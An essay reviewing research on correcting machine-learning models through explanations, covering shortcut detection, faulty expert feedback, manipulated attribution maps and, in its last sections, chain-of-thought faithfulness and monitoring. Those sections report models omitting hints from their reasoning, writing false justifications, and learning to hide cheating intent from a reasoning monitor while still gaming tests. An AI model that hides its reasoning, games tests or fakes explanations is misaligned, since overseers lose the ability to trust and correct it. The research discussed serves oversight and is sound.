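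The blur causes a different difficulty because it affects the whole background. A map that highlighted the background would show which area influenced the network, but not that the network was responding to a lack of sharpness. The maps of the blurred images mostly did not even highlight the background. Many unfamiliar features would cause the same difficulty, such as a slight change in reflectance at a wavelength nobody can see.

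A warning helps because people can check for a particular signal instead of searching for an unknown one. The warned participants with concept explanations could find the suspected signal in a list and read its score. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using explanations this way, to confirm a suspicion about a particular visible signal. This advice is discouraging for an expert who knows less than the model, because she can only suspect shortcuts she already knows about.

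### The clue may be there for a machine

People may miss a shortcut because the explanation contains no trace of it, or because they can't read the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the person with a classifier. For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to identify a network's group from a single explanation, using 70 networks from each group for training and the other 30 for testing. The classifier's accuracy on the test networks is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is chance.

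All the explanation methods scored above 0.5. On one set of simple shapes, attribution maps scored between 0.72 and 0.83 and influential training images between 0.80 and 0.89. On another set, of three-dimensional shapes, attribution maps scored at least 0.99 for every artefact. Concept explanations scored lowest, from 0.57 to 0.74.

The most surprising result comes from images from unaffected classes without any artefact. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that the maps for these images contain no obvious sign a human could use, yet the detector still recognised the faulty networks from maps of the three-dimensional shapes at least 98% of the time. It managed only 59 to 69% on the simpler shapes, so this result may depend heavily on the data.

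Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a toy test, they compared maps that were ideal for exposing a stripe with maps of pure noise. On the measure for an unknown signal, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished them. The detector scored 0.82 on the ideal maps and 0.51 on the noise. This weakens the case that Adebayo and colleagues built on similarity scores, but it does not affect their study of 200 people.

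This does not show that a machine could warn the expert about a shortcut nobody knows, because the detector learned from 140 networks labelled as faulty or not, and the faulty ones all relied on the artefact it later had to detect. Someone with a single network and no idea what is wrong with it has no such training set. A detector trained on many different planted shortcuts might recognise new ones, but Cardozo and colleagues did not test this. They did show that an expert's failure to spot a problem in an explanation is poor evidence that the explanation contains no sign of one.

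A more direct approach is to use software to find possible wrong reasons. A method called ACE cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and tests how much the network depends on each group, so the user doesn't have to think of the concepts herself. When Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation step on their altered images, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of them and did not work for the stripes or the blur. For the tag, 25% might be enough, because ACE pools segments from many images and a person needs to see the tag only once. But this kind of method can't find a wrong reason that isn't a visible piece of the image.

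### Errors that the queried cases never show

Experts can also miss a fault if they are shown only cases on which the model is uncertain. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, point out that this selection leaves out "unknown unknowns", regions where the model is confident and wrong, so the expert never sees an explanation from them.

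Popordanoska and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane. One hundred red points form 25 small clusters on a grid, and 941 blue points fill the space between them. A classifier that starts with a handful of examples finds a few red clusters and labels everything else blue. Its uncertain cases all lie on the edges of the clusters it has found, so it selects those for the expert's feedback, improves there and misses the other clusters. Meanwhile, the expert sees the answers and explanations improve and wrongly concludes that the model works, even though every explanation she saw may have been faithful. They call this narrative bias.

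In their remedy, explanatory guided learning, the machine presents a global explanation, a simplified summary of its behaviour across all cases. The expert uses it to look for mistakes and supply examples that correct them. In the first version, the summary consisted of ten clusters. In *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) replaced the clusters with a list of rules, usually 5 to 30, extracted from a decision tree trained to imitate the model. One rule from a hepatitis dataset predicts death for patients aged 38.5 to 48.5 whose alkaline phosphatase, a blood value, is above 73. A doctor can judge such a rule without waiting for a patient who fits it to come up.

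Narrative bias is the model's score on the cases that the supervisor saw minus its score on the test data. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On the red and blue points, uncertainty-based active learning overstated the model's quality by 0.34, averaged over 100 rounds. With guided learning the bias was −0.69, so the model did much worse on the cases that the supervisor saw than on the test data. The model also learned more with guided learning, reaching an average F1 of 0.70 compared with 0.52.

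These results come from simulated supervisors with access to the true labels. At each step, the software picked a rule, usually the least accurate one, and returned a case that the model got wrong. Such a supervisor could hardly have formed too favourable an impression of the model, so the figure of −0.69 was close to guaranteed. Popordanoska and colleagues also simulated less attentive supervisors, who picked the worst rule only 50 to 80% of the time, and the model did nearly as well. But even these supervisors returned real mistakes by the model for as long as there were any.

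The gains in accuracy were less consistent on real data. Popordanoska and colleagues took 15 public datasets and created confident errors by flipping the labels of some clusters of cases. Guided learning had the best or joint-best average F1 on seven of the datasets. On another, about forged banknotes, it scored 0.77, while the best form of active learning scored 0.85. No human supervisor could have recognised the flipped labels as correct, because the researchers had assigned them at random.

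A global explanation shows an expert who knows less than the model how it behaves in neglected regions, but she still has to recognise a bad rule when she reads one. The hepatitis rule is easy to judge because it uses quantities that doctors already use, whereas a rule about an unnamed texture would be much harder to judge. A short list of rules also only approximates the model, so it can leave out a shortcut she needs to see, especially one that affects few cases. Popordanoska and colleagues accept that reading the rules takes effort, and suggest showing them only occasionally, for example when further feedback has stopped changing the model.

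### One shortcut in front of another

Corrections can reveal a hidden shortcut, as they did with the dark corners in the skin-lesion photographs. Friedrich and colleagues present this as a benefit of interaction, since the user learns something about the model that she would not have learned from looking at its explanations once. This probably happens because a dominant shortcut takes up most of the attribution map, and once training suppresses it, the next one becomes visible. An expert could use this deliberately by correcting what she recognises, retraining the model and checking its explanations again.

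The evidence for it is a striking example of an attribution map, with no count of how often such discoveries occur. The people behind it were researchers studying shortcuts, so they were more like the warned participants in the dog study than like staff in a busy clinic. Repeated correction also has no natural stopping point, because when the maps finally show nothing suspicious, the shortcuts may be gone, or the remaining ones may be of a kind the maps can't show. In one of Friedrich and colleagues' own examples, a common type of attribution map did not highlight the planted patch in a picture of a digit, although the network's test accuracy showed that it had learned to use the patch.

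### When the machine says where to look

If a warning helps people so much, perhaps the machine could provide it. Merker, Walker and Bobu tried this in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), using a robot arm that learns from human demonstrations to carry a mug of coffee across a table. A good demonstration keeps the mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. A person who concentrates on some of these aims tends to neglect the others, and the robot can't distinguish an aim the person neglected from one they don't care about.

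Their method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If people always hold the mug upright, they probably care about keeping it upright. If the distance to the laptop varies widely, they may not have been paying attention to it. The software compares this variation with simulations where the features that mattered are known, and infers which feature the person most likely neglected. The robot then names the feature, for example by saying it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

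Twelve people taught a real robot in three ways: without guidance, after watching it carry out what it had learned, and after hearing which feature it was uncertain about. Merker and colleagues then measured how well the robot's reward function, its learned standard for good movements, picked out movements that met all four aims. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose by 0.021 after people heard which feature the robot was uncertain about. It fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after they watched the robot.

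The participants' own reports are more relevant to whether people notice a fault. After hearing the hint, they overwhelmingly said they had emphasised the feature it named. After only watching the robot, they frequently picked the wrong feature, even though they knew all four aims and had just seen the faulty behaviour. Five of the twelve still preferred watching the robot, the same number as preferred the hint, and some of them liked having a concrete movement to correct. People may therefore prefer a form of explanation that doesn't help them find the fault.

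The improvement is small, and the hint was only one of its causes. The software also gave the new demonstrations more weight for the feature the robot had named, because it could assume they were mainly about that feature. Without this weighting, the hint led to a loss of 0.017, about the same as the other two methods. With the same weighting everywhere, the three methods no longer differed significantly. The researchers also set the hint in advance so that it always named the right feature, which let them separate the value of a hint from the accuracy of the software.

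This method would be less helpful for a network that has learned a shortcut. The robot asks about a feature when it varies widely, but a model learns a shortcut because it is consistent. The gel around infected leaves looked much the same in every image, so a similar test would probably have taken it for something the experts cared about. The robot also chooses its questions from a list of features that people have already named. In simulations with additional objects on the table, Merker and colleagues had a language model shorten this list to the features a typical human would consider necessary and told it to drop any whose importance was unclear, so an unfamiliar feature would be among the first removed.

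## What happens when the expert's correction is wrong?

An expert may reject an unfamiliar feature in an explanation even though it is a discovery. How much harm that mistake does depends on what the model uses instead and on what would have happened if she had left the feature alone.

Take an invented diagnostic model that can rely on one of two features. The familiar feature gives the right answer for 80% of patients at any hospital. The unfamiliar one is right for 90% if it is a genuine sign of disease. If it is a shortcut, it works where the training data came from, but at the next hospital it is right only 50% of the time. Let *p* be the probability that it is genuine. At the next hospital, a model that follows the unfamiliar feature has an expected accuracy, in per cent, of

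90*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 + 40*p*.

Masking the feature makes the model rely on the familiar one and gives 80%. Keeping the feature is better only if the probability *p* that it is genuine exceeds 75%. The threshold is high because masking a genuine discovery loses 10 points, while keeping a shortcut loses 30. If the shortcut still reached 70% at the next hospital, the threshold would drop to 50%.

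At *p* = 0.5, masking the feature gives an expected accuracy of 80, and keeping it gives 70. An error-free test of the feature would give 85, because the model could keep the feature when it was genuine and mask it otherwise. The test helps most at *p* = 0.75, where it adds 7.5 points. At *p* = 0.95 it adds only 1.5, because keeping the feature without testing it is already nearly as accurate.

We can use the same figures to check whether following an imperfect expert improves accuracy. In the earlier invented example, she faced 30 shortcuts and 70 discoveries, and rejected 18 of the shortcuts and 14 of the discoveries. If these features had the accuracies above, keeping them all would give an average accuracy of 78, and masking them all would give 80. Following her verdicts would give 82, even though 14 of her 32 rejections are wrong. A test that separated shortcuts from discoveries perfectly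 would give 87. An expert who rejected both kinds at the same rate could do no better than 80, which software could reach without her by masking every unfamiliar feature.

This arithmetic assumes that a correction removes exactly the feature she rejected and leaves the rest of the model intact. Neither assumption is safe.

### Experiments with faulty masks

In their comparison of six correction methods, Friedrich and colleagues also tested two kinds of faulty feedback on the pictures with planted patches. Incomplete masks covered only half the region a correct mask would. Arbitrary masks marked a 5-by-3-pixel rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom rows, away from both the digit and the patch. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a network given no corrections.

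| Method | Digits, arbitrary | Digits, incomplete | Digits, correct | Clothing, arbitrary | Clothing, incomplete | Clothing, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on input gradients | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| Penalty on a coarser map (RRR-G) | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| Penalty on influence functions (RBR) | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
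| Penalty on contextual decomposition (CDEP) | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
| Reward for right regions (HINT) | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
| Counterexamples | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

On the digits, four of the five methods that change the loss did about as well with half the region marked as with all of it. On the clothing, the gradient penalty lost 7 points and RBR lost 13, so "nearly on par for all methods" is too generous a description of incomplete feedback by Friedrich and colleagues. Counterexamples had the largest drop on both datasets. The original pictures stay in the training data with their patches, and the added copies still contain half a patch, which leaves much of the clue in place.

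Arbitrary masks should change nothing, because they are unrelated to the patch and the object. Two methods failed this check. RBR lost 22 and 37 points, but its results varied so much over five runs (standard deviations of 40 and 25 points) that the averages are a poor guide to a typical run. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that training sometimes collapsed into guessing. CDEP, by contrast, gained nearly as much from meaningless marks on the digits as from correct ones. HINT had shown the same pattern when other researchers reran it with random regions on questions about photographs. An expert using such a method could give wrong corrections, see accuracy rise and conclude that she had been right.

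Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the methods are generally robust to faulty feedback. The test supports this for arbitrary masks on the digits, but those masks covered blank background, which held no useful information for the network. A confident expert makes a different kind of error, because the odd patch of leaf tissue they tell the model to ignore may carry information about the disease.

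She is also likely to make the same mistake every time. The network could still learn the value of a genuine sign if she masked it in only a few random images, but if she believes that healthy-looking tissue can't matter, she will reject it wherever it appears. Software may then turn her belief into a rule for the whole dataset, as it did with the biologist's rule about the background. Because the gradient penalty is efficient, a few dozen mistaken masks might be enough to suppress a discovery.

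Ross and colleagues' experiments with coloured images come closer to the case of a wrong correction than the experiments with arbitrary masks do, because some of the masks for the coloured images excluded rules that gave right answers. None of these experiments tested a mistaken rule from a real expert.

Friedrich and colleagues suggest weighting each correction by the user's knowledge and certainty. This would limit the damage from corrections she doubts and let her express that doubt, which the basic loop does not. But it would also give the most weight to the errors she is surest of, so it only helps if she is right more often when she is more confident.

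### Removing a real shortcut can also do harm

An expert's correction can make a model worse even when the expert is right. Khani and Liang (2020) find in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a feature with no real bearing on the answer can lower accuracy, and that the drop can be larger for some groups of people than for others.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the severity of an illness is 2*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are two real symptoms. A third trait, *c*, has no effect on severity. The records also contain a billing score, *s* = *a* + *b* − *c*, which doesn't cause anything. Every patient in the training data has *a* = 1 and *b* = *c* = 0, so the severity is always 2 and the billing score is always 1. Many combinations of weights fit these records. Training that selects the smallest weights gives *a*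 and *s* a weight of 1 each, so the model predicts severity as *a* + *s*.

An expert now rejects the billing score, quite correctly. The retrained model puts all its weight on *a* and predicts 2*a*. The two models treat later patients differently:

| Patient | True severity | Prediction with the billing score | Prediction without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *a* and *b* | 3 | 3 | 2 |
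| *a* and *c* | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The correction helps patients with *c* but harms patients with *b*, because the billing score carried information about a symptom absent from the training data. If more patients have *b* than *c*, overall accuracy falls. The expert's judgement that billing has nothing to do with illness was sound, but the model had no other source of information about that symptom. In the hospital example, masking the unfamiliar feature therefore may not leave the model at 80%.

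This kind of harm is hard to recognise because accuracy often falls for a harmless reason after a correction. Schramowski and colleagues trained a network on photographs of five kinds of object and found that it recognised horses by a source tag in the lower left corner. After they corrected it, accuracy on the test photographs fell from 78% to 73%. As with the sugar beets, the drop may only reflect the loss of the shortcut, but the network may also have lost something useful. We can't tell which from the overall accuracy.

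### What corrections do to the expert's trust

A wrong verdict can also lead the expert to distrust a model that deserves her trust. Schramowski and colleagues open their paper with an imagined plant physiologist who dismisses AI as useless after learning that an accurate network relied on irrelevant clues. They also ran a trust study with 106 participants, and conclude that interacting with explanations encourages trust in a model, or discourages it where that is appropriate. Whether distrust is appropriate depends on whether the model's reasons are bad or only look bad. A network that detects a real early sign of disease in tissue without symptoms gives right answers for reasons that look wrong, and an expert who knows only what she can see would probably distrust it as much as a network that relied on irrelevant clues.

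Giving feedback may change her impression too. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, ran three experiments with systems that never learned from their users. In the first, 107 people checked 90 images in which a system had supposedly detected human faces. Some participants only said whether each result was right, and others also redrew the boxes around the faces. The researchers had produced the results by hand and kept their accuracy at 80% throughout.

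Honeycutt and colleagues state in their abstract that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when the task had an objectively right answer. But in this experiment they found no significant difference in trust between people who redrew boxes and people who didn't, and the difference in perceived accuracy narrowly missed significance. The people who redrew boxes did have a more negative view of how the system had changed over time. An earlier version of the experiment, which supplied part of the data, had found lower trust. Whether participants believed the system was learning from them made no significant difference.

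The other two experiments are closer to explanation correction. A classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and highlighted the five words that contributed most to each decision. One group gave no feedback, a second corrected the subject and rated the words, and a third did the same but also replaced words that seemed less relevant. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust, perceived accuracy or the perceived relevance of the words among the 144 crowd workers and 94 students who took part.

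But people in every group thought the classifier became more accurate over the three rounds, although its accuracy also stayed at 80%. The students, who saw the passages in varied orders, rated the highlighted words as more relevant in the last round than in the first. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants were adjusting their own idea of the task to accept the system's reasoning.

If experts react in the same way, their impression that the model has improved is poor evidence that a correction was right. Familiarity could also lead someone to accept a shortcut they would have rejected on the first day. But these participants could easily judge the answers themselves, and the experiments don't show how a specialist reacts to a feature she doesn't recognise.

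### Limiting the damage from occasional errors

Theorists have asked how much harm a bounded number of bad corrections can do. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studies a learner that explains each answer by pointing to an earlier example. It might call a new animal a zebra and show a zebra it has seen before. The teacher responds only when the answer is wrong, giving the right label, "horse", and naming a feature that separates the two animals, here the absence of stripes.

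Let *d* be the smallest limit on mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee when the teacher always follows the rules. Feature feedback can make *d* very small. Suppose every example has infinitely many yes-or-no properties, and the label always matches a particular one. A learner that receives only labels can keep making mistakes forever. With feature feedback, the learner can answer "no" until its first mistake, when the teacher names the property that determines the label, so *d* is 1.

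Now suppose the teacher breaks the rules in at most *k* rounds, by giving a wrong label, a wrong feature or both. Bar Oz and colleagues propose running the best learner and restarting it whenever it has made *d* + 1 mistakes. A teacher who followed the rules could not have caused that many, so each restart means that at least one bad round has occurred. There can be at most *k* restarts, and the final run adds at most *d* mistakes, so the total is at most

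*k*(*d* + 1) + *d* = (*k* + 1)*d* + *k*.

With *d* = 10, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes if the teacher is perfect and at most 43 if the teacher has three bad rounds, so each bad round can add 11 mistakes. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that for some problems no learner can guarantee fewer than (*k* + 1)*d* − *k* − 2 mistakes, where *k* is the number of bad rounds, which gives 35 in this example. For a randomised learner that receives only labels, the best bound is *k* plus a term that grows like √(*kd*) + *d*, so once many labels are wrong, each further wrong label adds little more than one mistake. This supports Teso and colleagues' expectation that a wrong correction to an explanation can do more damage than a wrong label.

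In the proof of the lower bound, the extra damage arises because one bad correction can spoil good ones that build on it. Bar Oz and colleagues construct a teacher whose hints reveal nothing until the learner has collected *d* of them about the same earlier example. In a bad round, the teacher gives an example the wrong label. When the learner later uses that example to explain its answers, every hint it receives about the example is worthless, but the learner finds this out only after *d* mistakes. The damage is smaller in some problems. If the examples fall into *m* groups and a single feature separates any two groups with different labels, *d* grows like *m*² but each bad round adds only about *m* mistakes.

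The guarantee requires bad rounds to be rare, and it limits the number of mistakes without ensuring that the learner finds the right rule. An expert with a consistent false belief violates the protocol whenever that belief matters, so *k* keeps growing and the bound stops being useful. In the hardest problems, about one bad round in every 4*d* is enough to make the excess mistakes grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The protocol also doesn't correct a model that is right for the wrong reasons, because the teacher gives feedback only when the answer is wrong.

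### Interpreting feedback through what the expert believed

A consistent false belief is easier to handle if the software accounts for it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating feedback as a judgement of what the person thought had happened. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. Software that accounted for this belief could credit their approval to grasping.

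In their model, a person cares about certain features of an outcome, and *R_i* is the value she places on feature *i*. The true value of outcome *x* and her feedback on it are

*G*(*x*) = Σ_i λ_i(*x*) *R_i*  and  *F*(*x*) = Σ_i ε_i(*x*) *R_i*,

where λ_i(*x*) is how strongly the feature is actually present and ε_i(*x*) is how strongly she believes it to be present. The software knows *F* and needs to find *G*.

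This example simplifies one about code from Lang and Forré, using two features and invented numbers. A reviewer gives 2 points to a program that works and takes off 5 for a security flaw, but the software learning from her ratings isn't given these values. Program A works and has no flaw, so she rates it 2. Program B works but has a flaw she misses, so she also rates it 2. If the software is built to assume she saw the flaw, it will infer that flaws don't matter to her.

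If the software accounts for her missing the flaw in B, it learns only that she values working code at 2. The value she places on flaws could still be anything, because she has not yet rated a program in which she saw one. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty "ambiguity" and define it as the set of differences between the true value function and every value function that fits the same feedback. If she then gives −3 to program C, which works but has a flaw she notices, the software can infer that a flaw lowers her rating by 5 points. It can also correct her rating of B from 2 to −3, even though she never realised her mistake.

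Ambiguity is guaranteed to disappear if the true features of every possible case can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the features the expert believed she saw in the rated cases. She can misjudge some cases as long as the software has an accurate model of how she misjudged them and she has seen enough others.

The software's model of her beliefs only has to cover her concepts, not match them exactly. This means that for any values she might hold, the model can reproduce both the true value of every outcome and her feedback. Suppose she thinks only of "flaws", while the software distinguishes flaws in the login from flaws in the payment system. Its model covers hers because it can give both kinds the same value. But if program C's flaw was in the login, her rating leaves the value of a payment flaw ambiguous. To resolve this, the software would need her rating of a program with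 a payment flaw she noticed, or prior knowledge that she treats the two alike. Lang and Forré prove that a model recovers the right values if it covers the true one and leaves no ambiguity.

Their work is theoretical. To put it into practice, they tentatively propose building the covering model from foundation models, large general-purpose AI models, because these may already represent human concepts and beliefs in a usable form. A wrong belief model could also do damage. If the software inferred that the reviewer had missed a flaw when she had seen it and considered it harmless, it would overrule a sound judgement.

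The method also requires information about which features each outcome really has. It can correct for the reviewer's mistake about program B only because the software has the information that B has a flaw. In the case of the symptomless leaf, the biologist clearly wants a diagnosis that will hold up in a field. A belief model could record that she rejected a patch of tissue because she thought it was healthy, and treat the rejection as a judgment about healthy tissue, but it could not determine whether that patch was healthy.

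## Does a corrected explanation mean that the reasoning has changed?

If a corrected model's new explanation no longer highlights the part an expert rejected, she may wrongly conclude that the model has stopped using it. Some correction methods train the model to produce exactly that kind of explanation, and it may have learned to do so while still relying on the rejected part.

The gradient penalty shows how this can happen, because it depends only on the effect of slight changes in the marked pixels. Suppose each of ten classes comes with a patch in its own shade of grey, and a network sorts the shades into ten bins and treats all shades within a bin alike. A slight change in shade then has no effect, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero, even though the patch still determines the answer. Only a change big enough to move the shade into another bin would reveal that the network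 relies on the patch.

An expert with independent knowledge can check whether the reasoning has changed. Everyone in the sugar beet study knew that the gel was irrelevant to a diagnosis, so the researchers could paint over it and see how accuracy changed. A biologist who rejects an odd patch of symptomless tissue has no comparable check, because she doesn't know how the answers should change once the network stops using it. The less she knows, the more she depends on the explanation map, which training has altered.

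### A second opinion on the same network

In their comparison of correction methods, Friedrich and colleagues measured how strongly the explanations still highlighted the shortcut. Their wrong-reason score is the percentage of the shortcut's area that is active in an attribution map. To calculate it, they keep only the map's positive values and count a pixel as active if its value exceeds a threshold, such as the average over all test maps. A region can therefore score 0 and still have some influence on the prediction, either because its positive values fall below the threshold or because it counts against the predicted class.

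The score was computed with three explanation methods: input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME. The gradient penalty acts on input gradients. Another penalty acts on Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser map from a late layer of the network. No penalty in the comparison acts on LIME, which hides parts of the image and records how the output changes.

| Training | Digits, gradients | Digits, Grad-CAM | Digits, LIME | Lesions, gradients | Lesions, Grad-CAM | Lesions, LIME |
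|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| Counterexamples | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

On the digits, the gradient penalty removed every trace of the patch from the input gradients, but the LIME score was still 32.1. The gradients alone would suggest that the patch had lost all its influence, while the LIME score suggests that about half of it remained. On test images whose patches had random shades, the corrected network was as accurate as one trained without patches, which it could not have been if it still relied heavily on the shade.

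The counterexample method is a useful comparison because it changes the data and never penalises an explanation. It restored accuracy just as fully, and its LIME score was 36.9, so a score in the thirties is probably what a network gets on these images when it largely ignores the patch. The same network scored 7.3 on input gradients, whereas the gradient penalty brought that score down to 0. The last few points of that drop probably changed little besides the map. Friedrich and colleagues call this overfitting to the explanation method.

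The skin lesion results are harder to interpret. The Grad-CAM penalty cut its own score from 35.2 to 0.9 and the gradient penalty halved its own score, but accuracy hardly changed. Friedrich and colleagues regard the lower scores as proof that corrections are useful even when accuracy doesn't improve. The test images had no coloured patches, so accuracy had little room to improve even if the networks had stopped using them. But the networks may instead have switched to another shortcut, or only the maps may have changed.

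In the supplementary test, the corrected network still did better when the patched images were included than when they were left out. This is only weak evidence that the patches still influenced it, because the patched images were all benign and may have been easy to classify anyway.

The scores don't always fall, either. HINT, which rewards right reasons, raised the Grad-CAM score on the digits from 38.7 to 46.8, although according to a caption in the paper, all methods reduced the scores on all datasets.

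### Attribution maps made to order

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that one can replace any classifier with another that gives the same outputs on all the data but has nearly any attribution map one chooses. The proof covers plain gradients and two related methods.

Their example is a bank that scores loan applications as

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income,

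where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is on a similar scale. The gradients are simply the weights, so the map exposes the discrimination. The bank now adds taxes as a third input. Taxes are always 0.4 times income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing a single decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. On the new map, gender almost disappears.

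Images offer far more room for this. Real images vary in only *d* ways, far fewer than the number of pixels, *D*. Training determines the classifier's slope only along those *d* directions, so most of the map consists of slopes that are not fixed by training. If all slopes lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the average squared difference between the map and the chosen target is at most *d*/*D*. For 784-pixel images that vary in 15 ways, this is about 0.02, compared with a largest possible value of 1.

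Anders and colleagues also did this in practice, by training networks to copy the outputs of an existing network while producing maps in the shape of the number 42. The maps' similarity to the target was about 0.8, where 1 is identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single manipulated network produced misleading maps with three gradient-based methods, on both training and test images.

Their training objective has almost the same form as the gradient penalty's, with one term for the outputs and another for the explanation. But Anders and colleagues set out to deceive, and their proof doesn't show that an expert's honest correction would have the same result. The freedom they exploit also makes corrections possible. If each digit always has the same shade in training, the labels don't determine what the network should do when a digit appears in a different shade, and the penalty can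 help determine it. But the penalty acts only on small changes to the input, which doesn't guarantee that the network treats large ones the same way.

A simple experiment would expose the bank's trick. Changing a woman's application to a man's, with the same finances, raises the score by 1.8 under both sets of weights, as much as 18 extra units of income would under the original weights. The experiment doesn't require a map, but someone has to suspect that gender matters before they would think to run it.

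Anders and colleagues propose a more robust map that discards every direction in which the data don't vary. In the loan example, the unmanipulated and manipulated classifiers then have the same map. Estimating those directions for one collection of small photographs took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

Although the projected map is hard to fake, it has another drawback, which is that it can hide the effect of a correction. In the earlier two-feature classifier, the training cases were (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the symptom and the shortcut always varied together. The uncorrected weights were (0.5, 0.5) and the corrected ones were (1, 0). Both become (0.5, 0.5) when projected onto the only direction in the original data, so the map no longer shows whether the model uses the symptom or the shortcut.

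### What written reasoning leaves out

Large language models can give their reasons in words. Many write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. An expert who knows nothing about gradients can read it and object to a particular step.

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether such texts mention what swayed the answer. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, they gave two models test questions with hints about the answer and examined the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models often wrote false justifications for those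 answers without mentioning the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that never mentions the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because the hint can still shape the written steps. According to Exame, they found that for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

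They also had three small models answer each question many times. When the hint came from a professor, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90% of the questions, but the other two did so for less than 50%. More attempts hardly helped when the hint came from black squares or metadata. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, but not the other hints.

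The objection is fair as a point about faithfulness, but it doesn't help the expert much, because she can only reject a reason that she finds in the text. The gel at least showed up on the map, whereas three quarters of Claude's texts contained nothing for her to reject. Asking the same question several times takes little effort and seems worthwhile, but it worked best for the kind of hint she would most easily have thought of on her own.

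Researchers can also test a chain of thought by altering it instead of counting mentions. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the text short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after they insert a mistake into a crucial step, that step probably didn't produce the answer.

Reading the reasoning can even make supervision worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of simulated work by GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model. According to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records with a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. The two models are closely related and may share blind spots, and in other researchers' tests,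 seeing the reasoning helped monitors find problems that they missed from the actions alone. But the result fits the worry that a plausible reason can lead a supervisor, whether a person or a model, to drop a justified suspicion.

### Training pressure on the text

Penalising a chain of thought creates the same problem as penalising an attribution map. In March 2025, OpenAI published a study in which one model read another's reasoning during training and looked for cheating, such as passing a programming test without doing the work. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reports that the cheating model often stated its intention. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Because the penalty applied to the written reasoning, the model could avoid it by changing what it wrote.

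OpenAI recommends in its guidelines of 29 September 2026 that automated graders, the models that score another model's work during training, should not have access to that model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally read the reasoning during part of the training for some recent models. It found no clear evidence of damage, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agrees with the analysis. That is reassuring about limited exposure of the reasoning to graders, but it doesn't show what sustained exposure would do.

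Monitorability is OpenAI's term for how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cheat. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concluded that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully at the scale then in use. A March 2026 study asked models to control their reasoning text, for instance by keeping the word "chromosome" out of it while answering a genetics question. Most succeeded less than 10% of the time, as The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports, and OpenAI took this as a good sign because a model that can't control its reasoning text can't easily disguise it.

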